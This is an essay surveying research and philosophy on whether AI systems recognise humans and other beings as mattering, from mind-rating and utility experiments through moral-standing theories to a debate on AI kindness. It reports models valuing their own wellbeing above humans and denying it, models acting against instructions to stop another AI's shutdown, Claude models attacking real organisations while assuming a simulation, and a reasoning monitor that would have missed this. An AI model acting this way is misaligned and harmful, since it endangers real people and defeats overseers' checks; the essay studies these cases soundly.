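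Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, asked three small models to rate how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with those of 500 people. They then suppressed the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, to estimate the effect of safety training. Separately, they added a signal that makes a model agree that it is conscious.

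| Thing rated | People's rating | Models as released | Refusal signal suppressed | Consciousness signal added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |

Safety training seems to have lowered the models' ratings of everything except humans, and animals ended up well below where people rate them. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers are teaching models a human-centered idea of what has a mind. The consciousness signal almost removed the difference between a human and a piece of technology, but the models remained about as good at working out what people in stories believe. A model's skill at predicting people may therefore be weak evidence of whether it regards them as special.

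The models in this experiment date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones. The consciousness signal also raised ratings for chatbots and technology far above people's, so it may partly have made the models rate everything higher.

### Exchange rates between lives

Ratings of minds don't show what a model would give up for whom. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this by giving models pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. For example, one outcome might be that a certain number of people in Japan were saved from a terminal illness, and the other that a different number were saved in the United States. From many such choices they estimated a utility, or degree of preference, for each outcome. They then fitted a curve for each group:

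U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people saved, and a and b are numbers estimated for that group. If two groups have the same a, saving one person from the group with the higher b counts as much as saving e^(d/a) people from the other, where d is the difference between their b values. When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of about 10 to 1, and a difference of 0.5 gives about 1.6 to 1. Modest changes in a model's answers can therefore change the exchange rate a great deal.

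Measured this way, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

The main objection is that the models may have interpreted the question differently. The researchers asked which state of the world the models would prefer, but didn't tell them that the people in the other option would die. A critic reran the experiment with the released code and added that statement to each option. In the critic's runs, the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives was 6.2 to 1 with the original wording and 1.7 to 1 with the new wording. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The study's first author replied that the question was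 meant to be about hearing news of the world, and that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to 1.

The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing may also depend on wording. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the critic found that the model put a much higher value on benefits to "you" than on the same benefits to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". It put an even lower value on them when the recipient was described as an AI assistant and the word "you" was left out. The high value for "you" may not reflect a preference for AIs, because the model may not have interpreted "you" as an AI.

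A later replication with a similar method found large differences by race, sex and immigration status in most of the models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but near equality by race and sex in Grok 4 Fast. There is little reason to trust the exact ratios, since they could be just as sensitive to wording. But some inequality remained in the critic's version too, and a model that says it would treat everyone equally when asked might not do so in a real emergency.

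### Favoring text that a machine wrote

A model can disadvantage humans without comparing them with AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models chose items described by a language model more often than people did. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models received two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by an AI, and had to recommend one. When GPT-4 had written the AI's version, GPT-4 chose it 88% of the time. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each advertisement chose it 28% of the time.

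The result was less clear for summaries of scientific papers. GPT-4 chose its own summaries 77% of the time, but the assistants also preferred them, at 60%, so those summaries may have been better. Both tests used few assistants. GPT-4 also tended to pick whichever product came first, but the researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency probably hid some of its preference for AI text rather than creating it.

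These models don't seem to have favored their own text. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's advertisements 89% of the time but its own only 74% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

They may not have been favoring AIs as a group either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose human and AI texts equally often when the texts were unlabeled. They chose the AI text 40% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 63% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human-written. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on human-written texts. The labels had small effects, and the direction differed between models.

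The preference that Laurito and colleagues found is therefore probably for a style of writing. A carpenter who writes her own advertisements could still lose work because her customers' AI assistants prefer the way her competitors' assistants write. This could happen even if the assistants have no view about carpenters or humans.

### What models do about animals and other AIs

Animals provide a test of whether models protect beings that can't reward them or complain. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. The models correctly identified such statements 86% of the time on average, but no model judged them morally wrong more than 53% of the time. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since people disagree about whether these statements are wrong, but it shows that a model can apply a moral category accurately without drawing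 the conclusion the category's inventors intended.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models acted when driving tractors in a simulated harvest. Whenever something blocked the way, the model could drive over it or go around it. Going around usually took 2 units of fuel, hitting a rock took 10, and driving over an animal took none. No tractor ever ran out of fuel. All the models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

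Each model was told that its score would depend partly on its morality, but not what counted as moral. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. One of GPT-4o mini's messages to the other driver, "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!", shows that it had identified the animal in front of the tractor.

Of the six models that could reason before answering, five drove over fewer than 6% of the animals. When the researchers removed morality from the instructions, all six drove over more than 84%. With morality still in the instructions, adding four sentences about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%, while filler text of the same length made no difference. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property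 more than the animals.

The models may have treated the animals as pieces in a game, although the instructions told them to act as though the consequences were real. The field also contained no humans, and a model that ignores a simulated opossum might still stop for a child. But the experiment gives reason not to assume that a model will protect what it can recognize. The models could identify the animals in both versions, and whether they spared them depended largely on one line of instructions.

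*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models sometimes acted against their instructions to keep another AI from being shut down. The researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may have been following patterns in human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the models have such an aversion, it might protect humans too, but the experiment didn't test that.

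### Mistaking real people for part of a simulation

A mind can have an accurate concept of a person and still decide that the people it is dealing with aren't real. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems. The models were being tested on attacking practice targets. They had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

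Anthropic's first account, in July, described these incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models had written.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers showed pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The original had the same evidence and abilities but also had a task to finish, and Anthropic calls its reasoning biased.

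The researchers then edited the evidence in the record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and restarted the model from points in that record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original incident, it had sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but this ignored what the step would do to anyone real. A false belief therefore explains only part of its behavior, and Anthropic also blames recklessness.

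Even a sincere belief that a simulation was likely would not have justified the attack. If harming real people would be 1,000 times as bad as failing the exercise, the model should stop unless the probability that they are real is below one in 1,000. If the model is 95% sure that nobody is there, that probability is still 5%, which is 50 times the threshold.

An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped at once, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often. A better test for telling real people from simulated ones would not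 have prevented this mistake, because the model was wrong about whether it had permission.

Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because a model that attacks only simulated targets harms nobody, provided it can distinguish them from real ones.

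The mistake can also spread from one system to another. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor classified the environment as simulated and the behavior as harming nobody. A monitor is a weak safeguard for people if it relies on the model it is checking to determine whether they are real.

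These events were rare and occurred in an unusual kind of test. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity, and the models kept to their assigned task. But developers have good reasons to test AI systems in simulations, and as those simulations become more realistic, real people will more closely resemble what the systems have encountered in tests.

### Categories learned from human writing

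All these systems learned from human writing, which limits what the experiments can show about other minds. Psychologists have published many descriptions of the triangle films, so a model may have read that one triangle is "coaxing" the other. The word "morality" changed how models drove a tractor because they had learned from people what the word covers. Agreement between models is weak evidence too. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggest overlapping training data as a reason. The same problem affects comparisons of how networks represent images and text.

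Kim and colleagues' results suggest that later training can also change how much mind a model attributes to animals while barely changing how much it attributes to humans. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Two models could therefore start from the same human concept of a person and apply it differently.

An AI trained only on data from radar and chemical sensors couldn't take most of these tests, because they are questions in English. Researchers would have to observe what it did when people were in its way, and its developers might not want to risk testing that with real people.

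## Which properties earn moral standing, and by whose measure

The models in HarvestBench identified simulated pigs and often drove over them anyway. Sensors couldn't determine whether doing this to real pigs would wrong them, because that depends on which properties give a being a claim to good treatment. Philosophers' four main candidates are being alive, being able to feel, having goals and being able to reason. Ali Ladak, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, notes that some philosophers use "moral standing" for whether a being counts at all and "moral status" for how much it counts compared with others. Both questions matter to humans because an AI could accept that people count and still rank them below something else.

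### Four candidates

The case for basing moral standing on life is that things can go badly for an organism even if it feels nothing. Road salt harms the trees along a highway because it stops them from growing and repairing themselves. It also rusts the signs, but that is only bad for the drivers who need to read them. The philosopher Paul Taylor called an organism a "teleological center of life" for this reason, and thought that each one has moral standing. However, handwashing kills many bacteria, and hardly anybody thinks this needs to be justified.

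In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) define sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They call it very plausible that sentience is enough for moral standing, because pain directly matters to whoever is in it. A horse with a stone in its hoof can be badly off without language or a plan for the future.

The third view is that a being has standing if it wants things. A mother wants her daughter to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that she is. If the daughter hides a miserable marriage for thirty years, the mother feels fine but doesn't get what she wants. If this makes the mother's life worse, then frustrating a desire can harm someone without changing how they feel.

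The argument that moral standing depends on reason comes from Immanuel Kant. A being that can reason can ask why others treat it as they do, judge their answer and hold them to it. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which started a long debate on the subject, the philosopher Allen Buchanan bases the status of persons on the capacity to give and respond to reasons. This helps explain why a surgeon needs a competent adult's consent to operate but a vet doesn't need a dog's. But newborn babies can't give reasons either, so people who hold this view need another basis for protecting them.

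| | Alive | Can feel | Has goals | Can reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn infant | Yes | Yes | Simple ones | Not yet |
| Octopus | Yes | Very probably | Yes | Solves problems, but can't discuss reasons |
| Bacterium | Yes | Almost certainly not | Only as a thermostat does | No |
| Company | No | No, though its staff can | Yes | Through its staff |
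| Language model | No | Unknown | Disputed | Apparently |

Some of these properties were once in doubt even for humans. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors thought babies' nervous systems were too immature for them to feel pain as adults do.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes that any person must have agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. The evidence that language models meet these conditions was mixed. They did better than humans on some tests of understanding others, but small changes in wording affected their results. Ward knew of no test for whether a model can examine its own goals and change them. Models that now work alone on long tasks have a better claim to agency than the ones in those studies, but we can't tell from this whether they feel anything.

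Two minds could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about who matters, because the entries don't determine which column to use. A mind that used only the "alive" column would grant moral standing to a bacterium as well as to us, but not to any company. One that used only the "can reason" column might include the company and the language model but exclude the baby.

An AI that detects agency perfectly could still fail to protect humans. Suppose it gives standing in proportion to how capably something pursues its goals. A large company pursues goals in forty countries and adjusts them every quarter, while a newborn mostly wants milk and warmth. If a power cut forced a choice between the company's computers and the heating in a maternity ward, this AI would choose the computers without making any factual error about the company or the newborns.

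### Agency without feeling

Long and colleagues ask whether a system could be a moral patient because of its agency alone, even if it had no experiences. They set aside thermostats and simple game-playing programs, and describe three levels of what they call robust agency:

- An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own desires, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes.
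- A rational agent can also ask whether its beliefs and aims are justified, and adopt principles to live by.

An intentional agent has desires that others can frustrate. Long and colleagues point out that, on some views, frustrating a person's desires can harm them even after death. If a novelist asks a friend to burn an unfinished book and the friend publishes it after her funeral, the novelist never feels anything, but many people would say that the friend has wronged her. An agent that can reflect has some desires that are its own in a further sense, because it has considered and endorsed them. Rational agents can also make agreements, and some theories treat these agreements as the source of rights.

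The novelist had feelings when she made the request, so her example doesn't show that anyone can harm a being that has never felt anything. It's also possible that real desires require consciousness, in which case an unconscious system has none to frustrate. Long and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and claim only that there is a realistic chance that robust agency is enough for moral standing.

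Other thought experiments try to separate the possible grounds for moral standing. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain, and thinks it would be wrong to kill one. But Vulcans can also have goals, so it is hard to tell whether their consciousness or their goals make killing them wrong. Chalmers thinks they would matter even without desires. It is more controversial to claim that a being matters if it only sees colors passively and wants nothing, which suggests that people sympathize with Vulcans at least partly because Vulcans can have goals. Qureshi and Wiblin report the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's argument that an AI might deserve moral consideration for its desires or autonomy even if it isn't conscious, and that consciousness alone might not be enough.

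This debate is usually about what humans owe AIs, but it also affects what an AI might conclude about humans. As Long and colleagues explain, each of us can be confident that other people are conscious because we know that we are, and they have similar bodies and behavior. An AI couldn't argue this way, because without experiences it would have no example of its own to start from, and with them it might connect them with some feature of computer chips that brains lack. A skeptical AI might treat what people write about pain as we treat a chatbot's remark that it feels tired.

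If robust agency is enough for moral standing, humans have a second way to qualify, which doesn't depend on the AI's view of consciousness. An adult human is about the clearest example of a robust agent. But the same criterion would also give standing to any AI that plans and reflects, which brings back Patel's worry about humans being heavily outnumbered. It would also offer little support for the standing of newborns, who can feel but can't yet reflect.

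Long and colleagues show how to act under this kind of uncertainty. They suppose a 30% to 50% chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness and, if so, the same chance that a certain AI is conscious. Multiplying these gives a 9% to 25% chance that the AI is conscious, and they think a realistic chance of harming a moral patient calls for reasonable precautions. An AI that was unsure whether humans are conscious could reason the same way, but only if it already cared about not harming conscious beings.

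### A formula for intelligence

Intelligence might seem to be a more neutral measure than any of these, since one could test it without first settling what consciousness is. The best-known attempt to define it for any possible system comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Formally, the intelligence of an agent π is

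Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program, an ant or a person.
- An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. E contains every environment whose behavior a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
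- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor. An agent that expects simple explanations will do well in simple environments, which get the most weight.

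One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next turn and gets a larger reward. Resting for the first two turns earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only its next reward will usually stay at the bottom, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb.

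Legg and Hutter use examples like this to rank simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that tracks which actions have brought rewards scores higher than either, and it improves if it remembers more and looks further ahead. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test.

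### The choice of reference machine

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, K depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter point out that this choice makes little difference to K, because any such machine can simulate any other with a fixed program. Switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of that program.

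But K is an exponent in the formula, so a fixed difference in length can change an environment's weight enormously. An extra 20 bits make the weight about a million times smaller. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that one can choose the weights so that 99.9% of the total belongs to a single environment, where an agent that first goes left gets the maximum reward forever and an agent that first goes right gets nothing, whatever it does afterwards. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, however well it would do in all other environments.

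A similar construction can favor any rule that a computer can follow. The favored environment behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, and gives no reward once the agent disobeys. With a suitable machine, even an agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score close to the minimum if it was built for one machine and is scored using another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is entirely subjective.

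They also say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and few people would choose a machine on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent. But nobody has found a way to say which machines are natural. One attempt, to average over all machines weighted by how easily they imitate each other, ended in a proof that no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the use of Occam's razor to justify defining intelligence this way.

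A very different mind might have its own idea of which environments are simple. If it evolved by coordinating thousands of copies of itself, it might naturally test others on tasks that require following ten thousand signals at once. Humans would do about as badly on these as ants. The mind could put us at a disadvantage without intending to, just as people did to octopuses when they made intelligence tests depend on language.

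### Humans and ants

In *Ethics and intelligent systems*, Drozdek (2017) reports a conjecture that superintelligent machines may, at best, treat humans as humans treat ants. Part of the worry is that such machines wouldn't consider us intelligent at all.

Even if a highly capable AI used a measure on which humans do well, its view of us could depend on how it compared the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ant might score 0.0001, a human 0.01 and the AI 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If the AI subtracts, humans and ants are practically the same, because 0.0099 separates them and 0.89 separates the AI from us. If it divides, we are 100 times as intelligent as an ant, and the AI is only 90 times as intelligent as we are. The measure gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

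The physicist David Deutsch argues that people also differ from ants in kind. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any calculation that a computer can, and can in principle understand any explanation. An ant can't do either. If this is right, no mind could be above us in quite the way that we are above ants. But a calculation that took an AI one second might take a person longer than the age of the universe, so the AI might give little weight to what we can do in principle. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposite view, that some features of the world may be as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's.

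If an AI decided that humans aren't intelligent, that would matter less if moral standing didn't depend on intelligence. People don't usually rank each other's moral standing this way. Doctors don't treat a mathematician before a cleaner, and a newborn gets far more protection than a crow, even though the crow can solve puzzles the newborn can't. But people often cite intelligence to explain why humans matter more than animals, and a more intelligent mind could use the same explanation against us.

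### A threshold above us

Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, question the assumption that artificial persons would have the same reasons to respect us as we have to respect each other. Artificial persons might be so different from us by nature that we couldn't live together peacefully. In Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock tells the Christians who despise him that Jews also bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. That is a good argument between beings with similar bodies, but it would have less force with an AI that could restore itself from a backup.

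One of Buchanan's critics imagines how beings more capable than us might reason about our moral status. In 2145, after generations of genetic enhancement, some people can learn a dozen languages, remember their early childhood clearly and almost never act against their better judgment. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they debate whether ordinary humans have the same moral status as they do. Just as we say that dogs have a lower status because they can't reason morally, some of the enhanced people can argue that we have a lower status because we reason so unreliably that we hardly count as moral reasoners.

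Buchanan replies that moral status has a threshold, and that humans have already passed it. In his view, anyone who can give reasons and respond to them is a person, and all persons have equal moral status. The enhanced beings would be more admirable than us, as a saint is more admirable than most people, but would not have a higher status. This fits Schwitzgebel's observation that we don't give people more moral weight for being more rational or feeling more joy.

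The critic answers that accountability comes in degrees too. A trained dog knows not to urinate indoors, and a small child can learn not to hit. If we can say this is too little accountability to count, the enhanced beings can say the same about ours.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* develops this problem into a dilemma. Suppose a being needs a certain degree of rationality to be a person. There is no good reason for someone just above that line to matter far more than someone just below it. So if persons matter far more than animals, it must be because they are far above the line. But some persons are further above it than others, so they should matter more than other persons. The paper concludes that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals, and that we should give up the second claim.

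A superior mind that accepted this argument would have no principled way to treat its own kind as equals while treating us as we treat hens. But it could give up equality and rank everyone, with humans far down. Buchanan's threshold protects us only from minds that set it where he does, and we should be a little suspicious of it because humans keep setting such thresholds just below themselves.

Equal moral standing might not protect us either. In a case from the philosopher Tom Regan, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Almost everyone would sacrifice the dog, and Regan's explanation is that the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would, even though all five have equal moral standing. If beings who expect to live for a million years took the places of the dog and three of the people, all five could still have equal standing, but the same reasoning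 would favor sacrificing the remaining human.

Schwitzgebel also argues that equality requires us to count individuals, and that AIs that copy themselves would be as hard to count as copied people. If an AI split into a hundred copies just before someone divided up a scarce resource, then merged again, one human could be competing with one claimant, a hundred, or some number in between.

### What evidence has done for animals

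Humans have already had to decide whether very different and less powerful beings matter. In 2021 the UK government asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to review the evidence on whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives can feel. The team examined over 300 scientific studies and used eight criteria, including whether an animal has nerves that detect injury, whether it will accept some harm to gain something else, and whether it seeks painkillers when hurt.

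Octopuses met seven of the eight criteria with high confidence. In one experiment, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a small amount of acid. The octopuses then avoided the chamber where this had happened, even if they had liked it before, and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anesthetic. Uninjured octopuses did not come to prefer the chamber where they had received the anesthetic. True crabs met five criteria. For example, shore crabs learned to avoid a dark shelter where researchers had given them electric shocks, although they normally hide in the dark.

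The animal welfare bill then before Parliament covered only animals with backbones until the government added octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives. It became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in 2022. This case is hopeful because a list of criteria and some careful experiments changed the octopus's legal position within months, even though people find its face hard to read and most of its neurons are in its arms.

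The change imposed few obligations, however. The Act created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare in making policy, and it requires ministers to respond. It didn't ban any method of catching or killing a crab. In its December 2025 animal welfare strategy for England, the government did say that boiling these animals alive was not an acceptable way to kill them.

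The evidence for chickens is at least as good. In 2000, researchers at the University of Bristol offered lame and healthy chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they took. Nobody needed to amend the 2022 Act to include chickens, because few people doubted that they could feel. British farms still raise and slaughter about a billion a year, mostly from breeds that grow so fast many have trouble walking.

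Some protections have improved, such as when the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012. But Long and colleagues estimate that farming, research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates and trillions of invertebrates every year. They think we have been slow to accept the evidence about these animals partly because we increasingly depend on the industries that use them.

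These cases suggest that evidence is better at persuading people that a being counts morally than at changing how they treat it. They can't tell us how an AI would behave, since it wouldn't share our desire to eat chicken. If an AI doubted whether humans can feel, we could offer it far more evidence than any octopus can. But if it depended on something that harmed us, as farms depend on fast-growing chickens, it could accept all of that evidence and continue the harm.

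## Whether an AI would protect agents far weaker than itself

Weak agents, such as chickens, have too little power to reward or threaten whoever decides how to treat them. Humans could be in the same position if AI systems came to run their own power stations and factories. An AI that no longer needed people would have few practical reasons to protect them, so their safety would depend on whether it cared about them at least a little.

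In 2023 two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, argued about how likely an AI would be to protect agents far weaker than itself. Soares had written that humans have cosmopolitan values, such as wanting many kinds of mind to flourish, but that an AI wouldn't acquire them just by becoming intelligent. Christiano didn't dispute this, but he objected to the stronger claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them to use their atoms for something else.

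### A millionth or a trillionth

Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and measured it by the share of resources a mind would spend on doing so. He thought humans would spend much more than a millionth. People kill cows because they benefit from it, but they wouldn't do it for a trivial reason, and they care a little about what cows want. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He thought this confidence was unjustified, because humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, are over a million times kinder than that.

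Such small fractions could matter because an AI might control so much. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and roughly one part in 2 billion of that reaches Earth. A billionth of the Sun's output would be about twice the sunlight Earth gets now. With only a trillionth, the oceans would freeze, but that is still nearly 20 times the power humanity uses today. Christiano similarly allowed that people might survive only as stored copies of their brains at a trillionth, but he didn't think anybody had to die at a billionth.

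He also argued that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has a million preferences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind (the numbers are invented). The probability that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. But this assumes that the preferences are independent. If they all came from one source, such as a reward for finishing tasks, having a million would be little better than having one. Another participant pointed out that, by the same reasoning, an AI might have a small desire to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might want things for us that we would hate, and denied only that it was likely to be indifferent.

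Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents of our history. For instance, our ancestors traded favors, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and used empathy to predict each other. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to repeat these accidents. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke. If ten independent factors add up, the total varies about three times less (a factor of √10), relative to its average, than any one of them does. Other minds would then probably have some of these factors or others like them. Christiano's argument holds if the factors are independent, but several of Yudkowsky's come from living in small groups of creatures with similar abilities. An AI that never lived that way could lack all of those at once.

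Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors weren't very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If being kind reduced an AI's rewards in training, further training would eventually remove its kindness. In most current training, though, being kind to people is a good way to earn rewards.

All these arguments concern motive. They take for granted that the AI has picked out humans and knows what they would like.

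### What counts as helping

Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. His main reply was that an AI could try to satisfy those preferences in many other ways. For example, it might grant wishes and leave alive only the people who wished carefully. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

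He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they understood friendship. He suspected that people who met a young alien civilization would want to teach it about friendship rather than give it what it wanted.

Someone who wanted to improve fish could know exactly what the fish wanted and still prefer to give them something else. That is a problem of motive, whereas deciding what counts as an agent, or what a baby wants, is a problem of recognition.

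Christiano answered that people who want to help usually consult those they are helping. If those being helped strongly dislike the proposed help, the helpers should try something different. He imagined a weaker species debating whether the humans about to arrive would murder them all. One member predicts that humans will "help" in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thought this was a strange prediction, since trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy too.

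This answer removes much of the recognition problem, because an AI can ask people what they want without a theory of agency. It still has to know whom to ask, and it must want to accept a refusal. An AI that treated companies as the agents, for example, would consult boards of directors and might never hear from the people who live next to a company's factory.

Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would never have chosen. An AI could offer a lonely man something to reduce his anxiety, then something to relieve his boredom, and finally something to remove his need for company. He might sincerely accept each offer, though he would have refused all three together. This is a good objection to asking for consent one step at a time. A considerate AI could also tell him where the steps were leading, but that requires more than respecting his present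 wishes.

The discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and alter them to suit itself. He thought the argument for this might support a probability of at least one in 1,000. The AI in this scenario recognizes people but doesn't want to keep them as they are.

### Whether kindness would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum that hosted the debate, expected that a mind that thought harder about kindness would find that it relies on confused concepts, such as "agent", "preference" and "existing". An AI could then stop giving humans any special consideration without feeling that it had abandoned its values. It might also come to care about idealized beings that resemble humans only slightly. Similarly, people who once honored sky gods and the spirits that made plants grow might be shocked that we do nothing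 for those beings, but we don't feel that we have become less kind, because we no longer think they exist.

This objection is mainly about recognition, and it resembles de Blanc's problem of an AI that replaces the categories used to state its goals. The comparison with gods is weaker than it looks, because we stopped caring for gods after failing to find any, while an AI that studied humans more closely would keep finding them. Habryka's point about idealized humans is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on a mistake about what exists. For example, someone who loves gardens could gradually come to love only perfect ones and pave over their own imperfect one.

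Christiano doubted that humans would lose 99% of their kindness toward existing beings if they reflected for long enough. Another participant added that an AI with any kindness would avoid ways of reflecting that it expected to destroy that kindness. Habryka replied that he expected the result of the AI's reflection to horrify him but not the AI, since the AI would start from different assumptions and revise them by different rules.

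Competition could also remove kindness, because if many AIs build successors and compete for resources, the ones that devote nothing to humans might expand faster. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, answered that an AI could care a little about people and still put staying in power first, so competition need not favor AIs that don't care at all. But he agreed that a desperate race could greatly increase the resources needed to protect people. If the waste heat from the AIs' industry boiled the oceans, saving people would require enormous shelters, and an AI willing to use a billionth of its resources might not be able to build them.

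### How precise the caring has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares developed their side of the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and in answers to readers' questions on its website. In one answer, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that care must be of precisely the right kind to do people any good. They list ways an AI could care about people and still fail them. The AI might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might put digitized humans in a simulated world and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered the world became its permanent dictator. It might also decide that all forms of life count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals, with over 50 billion in the world's soil for every person.

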